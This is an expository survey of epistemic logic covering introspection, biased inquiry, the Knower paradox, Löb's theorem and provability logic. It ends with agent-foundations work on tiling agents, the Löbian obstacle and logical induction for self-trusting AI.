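| original model | 1 | −1/3 |
| transitive closure | none | 0 |
| Euclidean closure | none | 0 |
| positive inference (left trace) | none | 0 |
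| full inference | 2 | +2/3 |
| introspection on p, at every world | 1 and 2 | +1/3 |
| introspection on p, only where Kp is true | 1 | −1/3 |

The two closures prevent the loss by removing information that is useful in other decisions. Suppose a different bet wins 1 if p is true and loses 3 if it is false. In the original model, the agent accepts this bet at world 1, where it knows p, and declines it elsewhere, so its expected payoff is 1/3. After either closure, it never knows p, so it always declines and its expected payoff is 0.

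With Crescenzi's positive inference, the agent keeps the gain of 1/3 from the bet on p and also avoids the loss from the original bet, because at world 1 it works out which world it is in and sees that it would lose. Full inference does better, because the agent always knows which world it is in. These improvements depend on new information about the world.

Introspection on p seems to turn the loss into a gain only because of world 2, where the deletion lets the agent rule out world 3 and win 2. But the agent does not know p at world 2, so it cannot introspect on p there. If it introspects only where it can, nothing changes and it still expects to lose 1/3. An agent that asked a reliable informant whether p is true would gain 1/3 legitimately, because at world 2 the informant would tell it something new.

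Introspecting at a world where the precondition holds is equally useless for any sentence χ and any decision whose payoffs depend only on plain facts. It deletes only links that start at other worlds, so the agent's possibility set and the payoff of each act at each world stay the same. Every act therefore has the same expected payoff as before, and the agent has no reason to change its choice.

Introspection of this kind can therefore improve only decisions that depend on the agent's own knowledge. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the agent knows p when the bet is settled, and loses 3 if it does not. At world 1, the agent declines before introspecting because it might be at world 2, where it does not know p. After introspecting on p, it knows that it knows p, so it accepts and wins. If the bet is instead about whether the agent knew p before introspecting, introspection does not change the bet's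 payoff at any world. The agent still cannot rule out world 2, where it would lose 3, so it still declines.

### Slanting an inquiry

Failures of introspection might also let people manipulate their own evidence. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines someone who wants evidence that they are popular, whether or not they are. Consulting only flattering sources does not help if they know they are doing this. They already expect flattery, so flattery that is fainter than expected is evidence that they are unpopular. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the expected change in the claim's evidential support is positive, given the inquirer's present evidence.

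If people always know what their evidence is and what it is not, their inquiries cannot be biased in this way. The bodies of evidence they might receive then correspond to the cells of a partition. A claim's present probability is the average of its probabilities within the cells, weighted by how likely each cell is, so the expected change in its probability is zero. This assumes that evidence is always true and that people forget nothing.

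Salow argues that without full introspection, biased inquiry would be possible. In one of his cases, a friend who knows whether a person is popular paints a white wall red if they are, and otherwise shines a red light on it. The person then looks at the wall. On some externalist views, someone who sees a red wall in normal light has conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone fooled by the red light learns only that it looks red. If the initial probability of being popular is 1/2, looking raises it to 1 if the person is popular and leaves it at 1/2 otherwise. The expected probability after looking is therefore 3/4, and looking cannot lower it.

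Another case uses Williamson's unmarked clock. The friend sets the hand to 53 minutes if the person is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. The person can rule out positions two minutes away from the true position, but not one minute away. If they are popular, they learn nothing, and their probability of being popular stays at 1/2. If they are unpopular, they can rule out either 52 or 54, which raises that probability to 2/3. The clock therefore provides evidence of popularity only when the person is unpopular.

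Salow thinks it is obvious that nobody could reassure themselves in these ways, and concludes that people's evidence always establishes what their evidence is. He also shows that any failure of introspection about true evidence contains the pattern of the wall or the clock, and that someone could use either pattern to set up a biased inquiry. In the three-world example, looking raises the average probability of ¬p from 1/3 to 1/2.

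A biased inquiry can still improve decisions. Suppose the person can bet on being popular, winning 2 if they are and losing 3 if they are not, so they accept only if their probability of being popular is above 3/5. After looking at the wall, they bet only if they are popular, for an expected gain of 1. After looking at the clock, they bet only if they are unpopular, for an expected loss of 3/2. The wall has the same structure as Bob's two states and satisfies Geanakoplos's conditions, while the clock violates transitivity and nesting. Someone who cares only about good decisions therefore has a reason to reject the clock but not the wall.

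An externalist could reply that people in these cases receive evidence of their popularity but need not become more confident, because they cannot tell that they have it. Salow answers with a case in which they can tell. If the person is popular, the friend presents a red wall and a real bird call. If not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to replace with an illusion. An unpopular person can rule out that the other one is the illusion, but not that both are real, so their probability of being popular rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A popular person becomes certain that they are popular. Since the probability rises in every case, someone who knows the set-up knows in advance that they will receive evidence of their popularity. The possibility sets have the same structure as those of the person who forgets bad news.

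Another reply is to accept that people know what their evidence is, but to describe that evidence differently. Following Stalnaker, Salow suggests that someone looking at the clock has evidence about their own best guess, which may differ from the hand's true position. When the hand is at 52, the best guess may be 51, which is strong evidence against 53 and therefore against being popular. This removes the bias, but only if people always know their best guess.

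Salow admits that his conclusion is radical, since it seems that rational people can be mistaken about almost anything, including whether something is part of their evidence. He suspects that a weaker principle would be enough, one that requires people to be sure their evidence is introspective even if it is not.

### Valuing information without full introspection

Dorst defends a position between full introspection and none. He starts from the idea that a rational person can be unsure what their evidence supports but should still treat that evidence as a guide. Under his principle Value, people should expect doing whatever their evidence recommends to be at least as good as any particular option. The agent in the three-world example violates this principle. At world 1, the agent expects to gain 1/2 by accepting the original bet. But it expects to lose 1/2 by doing whatever its evidence recommends,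 which means accepting at world 1 and declining at world 2.

A stronger and more familiar principle, Reflection, says that on learning that the evidence supports a claim to a certain degree, people should be confident in the claim to that degree. This is too strong for anyone who is unsure what their evidence supports. Suppose that in state 2 Bob thinks both states equally likely. If he learned that his evidence gives state 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, he should conclude that he is in state 2, since in state 1 he would be certain. Dorst replaces Reflection with Trust, which in its simplest form says:

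On learning that the evidence supports a claim to at least degree t, be at least t confident in it.

Bob satisfies Trust. If he learns that his evidence gives state 1 a probability of at least 1/2, he learns nothing new, so his probability for state 1 stays at 1/2, which is high enough. The agent at world 1 of the three-world example does not satisfy Trust. If it learned that its evidence supports ¬p to at least degree 1/2, it would conclude that it was at world 2, where ¬p is false.

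Value implies Trust, and Dorst proves that the two are equivalent in models where people are unsure what their evidence supports only because they are unsure what their evidence is. In these models, Trust holds exactly when the relation is transitive and is also truthful and nested among the worlds accessible from any given world. These conditions, which Dorst found before he learned of Geanakoplos's theorem, include positive introspection but not negative introspection. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to other experts who may be unsure of their own expertise. On its account, deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own.

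Nesting is the hardest of these conditions to justify. Suppose someone looking at two unrelated paintings can recognise a real one but not a fake. If only one painting is real, they cannot rule out that both are. The two cases where only one is real therefore have overlapping possibility sets, as with the wall and the bird call. Dorst replies that someone who sees that the first painting is real should be certain that if only one is real, it is the first. Since they cannot rule out that both are real, this conditional must also be true in that case. The same reasoning about the second painting implies that, in that case, if only one is real, it is the second, which contradicts the first conditional.

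He therefore divides the case where both paintings are real into several possibilities, according to which painting the person has firmer evidence about. Each mixed case then has access to a different one of these possibilities, which restores nesting. The division also blocks Salow's guaranteed evidence of popularity. The two illusion cases would each have access to a different part of the popular case, and at least one of these parts must have no more than half of the popular case's probability. In the illusion case with access to that part, the evidence would not favour popularity. But it is hard to say what makes the evidence about one painting firmer when both look equally convincing.

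Dorst also uses his result to defend the KK principle. If people should be certain of exactly what they are in a position to know, then Value implies that anyone in a position to know something is also in a position to know that they are in that position. Someone persuaded by the margin-for-error argument could instead reject Value. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. They hold that looking before acting is rational only when it is a way to do this. The answers to a question divide the worlds into cells, so Good's proof applies to anyone who chooses the best act for each answer. The agent offered the original bet cannot do this by looking, because after looking it bets at world 1, where it loses, and declines at world 2, where it would win.

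## What can an agent not know about itself when it can refer to its own knowledge?

Some facts depend on whether a particular person knows them. Suppose Dana's friends will hold a party for her if and only if she does not know that there will be one. Let p mean "there will be a party" and Kp mean "Dana knows that p". Her friends know the biconditional p ↔ ¬Kp, but Dana cannot know it. If she did, she could reason: "If I knew that there would be a party, there would not be one, and nobody can know something false. So I do not know it, and there will be a party." She would then know that there would be a party, so her friends would not hold one.

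### Self-defeating biconditionals

No agent with truthful knowledge can know p ↔ ¬Kp, whether or not it has introspection. The biconditional is true if p is true and the agent does not know it, or if p is false and the agent knows it. Truthfulness excludes the second case at every world, so the biconditional is equivalent to the Moore sentence "p, and the agent does not know p", which no such agent can know.

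Raymond Smullyan gives a puzzle of this kind in his book *Forever Undecided*. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visiting logician, "You will never know that I am a knight." If the native were a knave, his statement would be false, so the logician would at some point know that he is a knight, which is impossible. The logician concludes that the native is a knight, and so seems to know it, which would make the statement false. The logician avoids the contradiction because he cannot know that the island's rules apply to this native, even if they do.

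Beliefs can be false, so the matching biconditional for belief, p ↔ ¬Bp, is not equivalent to a Moore sentence. But an agent cannot believe it if its beliefs are consistent and positively introspective at every world.

1. Suppose the agent believes p ↔ ¬Bp. If it also believed p, it would believe Bp by positive introspection and ¬Bp by the biconditional. Its beliefs would be inconsistent, so it does not believe p.
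2. By positive introspection, the agent also believes the biconditional at every world compatible with its beliefs. The reasoning in line 1 applies at those worlds too, so it does not believe p at any of them.
3. The agent therefore believes ¬Bp. By the biconditional, it also believes p, which contradicts line 1.

Without positive introspection, a consistent agent can believe the biconditional. Removing the links from worlds 1 and 2 to themselves in the three-world example gives P(1) = {2}, P(2) = {3} and P(3) = {3}. The agent's beliefs are consistent at every world, because no possibility set is empty. At world 2, p is true and the agent does not believe it, so the biconditional is true there. World 2 is the only world in P(1), so at world 1 the agent believes the biconditional. It also believes p, and wrongly believes that it does not believe p.

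### Operators and predicates

In the models so far, K is an operator that attaches to a sentence to form a longer one, so a sentence built this way cannot contain itself. Whether p is equivalent to ¬Kp depends on the facts in the model, and the agent can fail to know that the two are equivalent.

K can also be a predicate that applies to the name of a sentence, so that K(‘φ’) means that the agent knows the sentence named ‘φ’. In a language that includes arithmetic, logicians can name each sentence with a code number and express operations on sentences as calculations with these numbers.

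This makes self-reference possible. By the diagonal lemma, for every property F that the language can express, there is a sentence S for which arithmetic proves S ↔ F(‘S’). To construct S, we define the self-application of a formula as the result of replacing its variable x with the formula's own code number. Let A(x) be the formula "the self-application of the formula with code number x has F", and let S be the self-application of A(x). Then S means that the self-application of A(x), which is S itself, has F.

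If F is "the agent does not know it", the lemma gives a sentence that is true if and only if the agent does not know that sentence. This biconditional is a theorem, so an agent that knows enough arithmetic knows it.

The risk of paradox comes from self-reference, not from predicates as such. *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* (de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi, 2023) discusses a consistent system by Brian Skyrms that uses a predicate for provability. The system has a series of languages, each of which can apply the predicate only to sentences of earlier languages. Conversely, Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* argues that using operators is not enough to escape the paradox.

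### The Knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination paradox. It concerns a sentence D that is true if and only if the agent knows that D is false. Kaplan and Montague make three assumptions:

- E1: if the agent knows ¬D, then ¬D is true.
- E2: the agent knows E1.
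- E3: if ¬D follows from E1 and the agent knows E1, then the agent knows ¬D.

The contradiction follows in four steps.

1. By the diagonal lemma, D ↔ K(‘¬D’).
2. Suppose D is true. By line 1, the agent knows ¬D, and by E1, ¬D is true. D therefore implies its own negation, so ¬D is true.
3. Line 2 derives ¬D from E1 and arithmetic alone. By E2 and E3, the agent knows ¬D.
4. By line 1, D is true, which contradicts line 2.

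Montague proved a simpler theorem in 1963. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, states it for theories that extend Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a theory is inconsistent if it has both of these properties:

- Truth: K(‘φ’) → φ is an axiom for every sentence φ.
- Necessitation: if the theory proves φ, it also proves K(‘φ’).

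The proof can use a sentence λ that is true if and only if the agent does not know it.

1. By the diagonal lemma, λ ↔ ¬K(‘λ’).
2. If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, and by line 1 the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know λ.
3. By line 1, λ is true.
4. The theory has now proved λ. By necessitation, the agent knows λ, which contradicts line 2.

This is Dana's reasoning again, but line 1 is now a theorem, so the agent cannot avoid the conclusion by failing to know that line. Neither proof uses the KK principle, so rejecting KK blocks neither. This proof requires the agent to know only one theorem, λ, and anyone who has followed the first three lines seems to know it. The assumption of logical omniscience therefore does not seem to be at fault, even though nobody knows every theorem.

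One response is to forbid self-reference, as Skyrms does in his languages. De Vos and colleagues object that this also excludes harmless sentences, such as Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is unprovable. They find no independent reason in Skyrms's work for excluding sentences like D.

C. Anthony Anderson keeps self-reference but divides knowledge into levels K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. Whatever the agent knows at any level is true, but it knows this about a given level only at the next level up. If D ↔ K₀(‘¬D’), the argument shows only that K₁(‘¬D’), which does not imply D. On this account, an agent that understands a proof about its knowledge at one level can gain knowledge at a higher level. This plausibly describes someone working through the paradox, although people do not mark levels when they say that they know something.

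Gorbow uses a single knowledge predicate and a separate truth predicate. He expresses truthfulness as the principle that every known sentence is true, and proves that his theory is consistent. But this moves the restriction from knowledge to truth, because the theory cannot also include "if ‘φ’ is true, then φ" for every φ. If it did, Montague's theorem would apply to the truth predicate.

### Löb's theorem

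Proof is a useful comparison, because its definition is much more precise than that of knowledge. Consider an agent that believes exactly what some formal system proves, and write □φ for "the system proves φ". *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives three conditions that Peano arithmetic and similar systems satisfy:

- P1: if the system proves φ, it proves □φ.
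- P2: the system proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- P3: the system proves □φ → □□φ.

P3 is a form of positive introspection. The system has no general principle that what it proves is true, and Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot have one. According to his theorem, if a system of this kind proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ.

1. Suppose the system proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S such that the system proves S ↔ (□S → φ).
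2. By P1 and P2, the system proves □S → (□□S → □φ).
3. By P3, it proves □S → □□S, and therefore □S → □φ.
4. With the assumption in line 1, this gives □S → φ.
5. By the biconditional in line 1, the system proves S, and by P1 it proves □S.
6. From lines 4 and 5, it proves φ.

A consistent system therefore cannot prove "if I prove φ, then φ" for every φ, since it would then prove every sentence. It can prove this only for sentences it already proves, where the statement is trivial. The limit applies even to perfectly reliable systems. Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic can add an axiom stating that everything it proves is true, but the new system cannot prove the same about itself.

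Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that the system is consistent, so by Löb's theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a system also can never prove that it fails to prove something. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a system that proved ¬□φ for any φ could prove its own consistency. So although the agent has positive introspection, it can never know that it is ignorant of anything.

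The sentence from the Knower paradox does not lead to a contradiction here. Let N be a sentence such that the system proves N ↔ □¬N. If N is true, the system proves ¬N. By P1 it also proves □¬N, and therefore N, so it is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent system proves ¬N, which makes N true. N is thus equivalent to the statement that the system is inconsistent, which Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, assuming that everything it proves is true.

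### Models of an agent that cannot certify itself

Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), adds one axiom to the basic logic of relational models:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains Robert Solovay's 1976 theorem that GL captures everything Peano arithmetic can prove about its own provability in this simple language. The axiom holds for every φ exactly when the accessibility relation is transitive and has no infinite ascending chain of worlds w₁Rw₂Rw₃…. No world can then be accessible from itself, because wRwRw… would be such a chain.

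To see why these conditions are sufficient, suppose □φ → φ is true at every world accessible from w, but φ is false at one of them. Since chains must end, there is a world v accessible from w where φ is false, but φ is true at every world accessible from v. Then □φ is true at v. Since □φ → φ is also true at v, φ must be true there, which is a contradiction.

We can turn the three-world example into a GL model by changing the possibility sets and keeping p true at 1 and 2 only.

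| World | P(w) | p | □p | □p → p | □(□p → p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3} | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | {3} | true | false | true | false |
| 3 | none | false | true | false | true |

No world is accessible from world 3, so □φ is true there for every φ, even ⊥. At worlds 1 and 2 the agent is consistent, but it cannot rule out world 3, where it proves p although p is false. It therefore cannot prove □p → p at worlds 1 and 2.

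This agent can believe a self-defeating biconditional. Let c be the sentence "I am consistent" (¬□⊥), which is true at worlds 1 and 2. At every world, c is true if and only if the agent does not prove c, so the agent proves c ↔ ¬□c. This does not conflict with the earlier result about belief, which assumed that the agent's beliefs are consistent at every world. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved in 1975 that GL has a solution for every self-referential definition in which the sentence refers to itself only inside □. All solutions to the same definition are equivalent.

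S4 also has positive introspection, but its relation is reflexive. An S4 agent knows only truths, and it knows this about itself, because K(Kφ → φ) holds for every φ. If we added the GL axiom to S4, we could derive Kφ, and therefore φ, for every φ. S4 is consistent because nothing in its language makes a self-defeating biconditional true at every world.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that S4 and S5 are therefore unsuitable for modelling people, who can understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2". He adds that logicians already accept self-reference when they define common knowledge as something that everyone knows to be common knowledge. But in that definition the defined sentence is not under a negation or in an "if" clause, and S5 with common knowledge is consistent. A defender of S4 can also deny that the troublesome sentences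 express propositions. For example, in a model with one world that is accessible from itself, no set of worlds is identical to the set of worlds where the agent does not know it. The defender must then explain why people seem to understand such sentences.

The problem also affects the interpretation of K as implicit knowledge, which includes everything that follows from what an agent knows. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* considers someone who knows the axioms of set theory. With minimal further assumptions, the person's implicit knowledge obeys the GL axiom. So if they know that "if A follows from what I know, then A is true", then A does follow from what they know. The chapter regards this as unacceptable. Everything that follows from knowledge is true, and it seems that a person could know that this holds for a sentence A even when their knowledge doesn't settle whether A is true.

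Another of Solovay's systems, which de Vos and colleagues also discuss as a response to the Knower paradox, avoids the contradiction by restricting necessitation. It includes □φ → φ for every φ, but we cannot infer □(□φ → φ) from this. If we read □ as knowledge, everything the agent knows is true, but the agent cannot in general know this.

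## How do formal models of reflective agents handle these limits?

An agent that cannot know in general that its knowledge is true has trouble relying on conclusions it has not reached yet. This problem can arise when it plans to think for longer or to hand its work to another agent that reasons as it does. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, ask what such an agent can know about its later self or its successor, and whether approximate self-knowledge is enough for trust.

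### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an agent acts only if it has proved, in a formal system T such as Peano arithmetic, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It cannot foresee which situations the successor will face, so it needs a general principle. For every action a,

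□Safe(a) → Safe(a),

where □ means "T proves that". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for the actions that it already proves safe. The agent would have to work out in advance every action that its successor might prove safe, which would make the successor pointless. Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor of its own kind, as identical tiles can cover a floor.

A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical summary of the draft, proposes an easier task. The agent would prove only that its successor never acts without a proof in T that the action is safe, and never builds a further successor without the same restriction. The agent might prove this by inspecting the successor's design, but it would still need the principle above to get from how the successor decides to the conclusion that its decisions will be safe.

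The obstacle applies only to proofs the agent has not seen. If the successor shows it a proof, the agent can check each step and has then proved the conclusion itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using this by letting the successor search for proofs but not act. An agent that modifies itself could similarly restrict which parts of itself it may rewrite. The drawback is that the successor cannot take any action until the first agent has approved it.

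The same paper extends Peano arithmetic with a predicate for assertibility. Such a system can prove that whatever it proves is assertible. It cannot also prove, for every φ, that φ is true if it is assertible, because the two principles together would give □φ → φ. The first agent can therefore trust that its successor's conclusions are assertible, but not, in general, that they are true.

Some people doubt that the obstacle needs solving. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, prefers to assume that some top level of the agent's learning method stays fixed. Such an agent never has to approve a replacement for that level. But it would still face the obstacle if it acted only on proofs and its plans depended on its later conclusions being true.

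### How trust runs down

An agent can prove that a weaker system is sound. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ and the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can only approve successors that use fragments of arithmetic.

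Starting higher only postpones the problem. An agent could use a system that lets it trust Tₙ for every finite n. But its successor has to use a particular Tₙ, which leaves only n more levels.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a way to avoid the descent, which they call parametric polymorphism. The system contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and for every φ it has this axiom:

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

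The axiom refers to the whole system, including itself, but it is consistent. When κ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true. Everything the system proves is therefore true when κ is 0, which makes the axiom true when κ is 1. Everything the system proves is then true when κ is 1, and so on for every whole number.

Suppose the agent's goal is that no disaster happens in the next κ steps, and its successor acts only on proofs that this goal will be met.

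1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that there will be no disaster for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over.
3. If the agent's own step is safe, that makes κ safe steps in all.

The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same system, and so can the successor. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always tile and never discovers anything about κ.

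The agent trusts its successor's conclusions only in a weakened form, so the method works only for goals for which that form is enough. This can be an advantage, because unlimited trust leads to what Yudkowsky calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It presses the button today unless it can prove that waiting will also work. If it trusts its successor completely, it can reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way someone presses it, so the agent waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

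An agent with the κ axiom avoids this. Its goal is that someone presses the button within κ steps. It cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ is 0, only pressing the button now achieves the goal. It therefore cannot prove that waiting works, so it presses the button.

### Certainty about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proof with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their language includes a symbol for the agent's own probability function, P. The agent should satisfy the following reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

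if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1.

They proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies it for all sentences at once. They found the result at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

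To see what the principle allows, let G be a sentence that is true if and only if the agent's probability for G is below 0.8.

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.8. By the principle, the agent is certain that it is. It is then certain of G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.8. The agent is certain that it is, and therefore certain that G is false. P(G) is then 0, which is also a contradiction.
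3. So P(G) is exactly 0.8.

If the agent were certain that its probability for G is exactly 0.8, it would be certain that G is false, and its probability for G would be 0. The reflection principle makes the agent certain only that the value lies between 0.79 and 0.81, between 0.799 and 0.801, and so on. The agent also gives a probability of 0.8 to the false claim that the value is below 0.8. These probabilities are coherent because the agent leaves open the possibility that the value differs from 0.8 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than any positive rational number.

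Both inequalities in the condition have to be strict. A comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes the condition as a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(G), a and b are all 0.8, that version would make the agent certain that P(‘G’) is both greater than 0.8 and less than 0.8.

Exact positive introspection fails for certainty. Let C be true if and only if the agent's probability for C is below 1. If P(C) were below 1, the agent would be certain that it was, and so certain of C, which is a contradiction. Therefore P(C) is 1. But C is equivalent to the claim that P(‘C’) is below 1, so the agent is also certain that it is not certain of C. The agent is right only about approximations, such as that its probability for C is above 0.999.

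This failure also occurs outside Christiano and colleagues' construction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) studies axioms for a probability predicate that can apply to sentences about probability. In one of its systems, "has probability 1" obeys the basic logic of relational models, and the paper raises the question of what its full logic is. That logic cannot include positive introspection. If the system proved that every sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1, Löb's theorem would apply to probability 1. Since the system rules out a contradiction having probability 1, it would then prove a contradiction. The paper expresses the hope that a system could consistently state that everything it proves has probability 1, which is weaker than stating that everything it proves is true, because a sentence with probability 1 can be false.

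Another response leaves some probabilities undetermined. *How to express self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) extends Kripke's method for handling truth to relational models with probabilities. This allows probability to be a predicate while keeping possible worlds. However, the agent has no definite opinion about some sentences, because the semantics may settle only that their probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive.

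Christiano and colleagues show that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but not how an agent could compute one. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far this problem can be avoided. If an agent gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every falsehood 0, no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth. If the requirements on the agent's probabilities are based on provability instead, arithmetic can define suitable probabilities, but under the most natural version of these requirements, no suitable probabilities are computable.

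### Logical induction

An agent can still compute approximations that improve with time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that assigns new probabilities every day while a separate process proves theorems. The paper treats Pₙ(φ), the agent's probability for φ on day n, as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

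"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that satisfies the logical induction criterion. On any day, the algorithm assigns a probability above zero to only finitely many sentences, so its probabilities are not yet coherent. They become coherent only in the limit, which no computer can calculate.

Their introspection theorem is about sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a computer can generate efficiently. Choose a lower limit aₙ and an upper limit bₙ for each day, and any efficiently computable sequence of positive tolerances δₙ that shrinks to 0. There is then a sequence of positive errors εₙ, which also shrinks to 0, such that for every n:

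- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

The limits can depend continuously on the agent's own prices, but a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the theorem only for limits that a computer can generate efficiently.

For example, let the limits be 0.6 and 0.8 every day, and let δₙ be 1/n.

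| Day | δₙ | Pₙ(φₙ) | Probability that Pₙ(φₙ) is between 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.7 | above 1 − ε₁₀₀ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.795 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.85 | below ε₁₀₀ |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.795 | above 1 − ε₁₀₀₀ |

On day 100, the value 0.795 is too close to the upper limit for either condition to apply, but by day 1,000 the tolerance is small enough. The theorem gives no upper bound on ε₁₀₀ or ε₁₀₀₀, though, and if ε₁₀₀ is 1, it guarantees nothing on day 100. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to predict what the agent will believe about its probability for a particular sentence on a particular day, since it may not yet have learned how the two are related.

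The theorem also explains how the agent deals with paradoxical sentences. Let χₙ be true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) is below 0.8. Suppose that late in the sequence, when the tolerance and the error are tiny, the agent gives χₙ a probability of 0.75. By the theorem, the agent is almost certain that this probability is below 0.8, so it should be almost certain of χₙ rather than give it 0.75. A probability of 0.85 fails too, because the agent would then be almost certain that χₙ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 0.8.

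Buying χₙ pays off when its price is below 0.8, and selling it pays off when the price is above 0.8. A trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 0.8, because its orders must by definition vary continuously with the price. At some price in between, it does neither. As a result, the agent's prices settle so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side they are on.

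A logical inductor also learns to trust the system behind its theorems, as long as that system is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, its probability on day n that no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that the system is consistent, with no limit on proof length, does not approach 1. An agent that assumed consistency until it found a contradiction would also satisfy the first result, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems that it can list efficiently, long before it could find the contradictions by searching for proofs.

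### Trusting one's later beliefs

The tiling agent needed to know that its successor's conclusions would be true. A logical inductor has a probabilistic version of this knowledge about its own later beliefs. For example, its present probability for φₙ approximately equals the probability it expects to assign on a chosen later day. An agent can satisfy this equality without trusting its later beliefs. Suppose it assigns φ a probability of 1/2 and is certain that tomorrow it will assign φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected future probability is also 1/2, although it expects to be completely wrong.

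Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a further theorem. Roughly, given that the agent will later assign φ a probability above p, φ is at least about p likely. This resembles Dorst's principle Trust, with the agent's later probabilities in place of what its evidence supports. The exact version is false. For example, let φ be true if and only if the agent's later probability for φ is below 0.5. Then if that probability will be at least 0.5, φ is certainly false.

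The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a weight. The weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises in a straight line between them. With T for the truth value of φ (1 if true and 0 if false) and w for the weight, the theorem says that

the expected value of T × w is at least p times the expected value of w,

apart from an error that shrinks to 0. As an example, let p be 0.9 and δ be 0.02. Suppose the agent thinks that its later probability for φ will be 0.95 with probability 0.3, 0.91 with probability 0.2, and 0.4 with probability 0.5. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the expected weight is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The expected value of T × w must then be at least about 0.36, which is 90% of 0.4. In the cases where the agent will be confident, weighted in this way, it already considers φ at least about 90% likely.

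If the agent learns that its later probability for the paradoxical sentence will be exactly 0.5, it concludes that the sentence is false. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5. The agent trusts its later self but recognises that paradoxical sentences will mislead it.

This is as close as any of these models comes to the principle that Löb's theorem blocks, but it may not help an agent that must decide about a successor now. The guarantees hold in the long run, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* says that the bounds on how soon they take effect are poor, and that the algorithm wastes resources and does not make decisions, even about what to think about.

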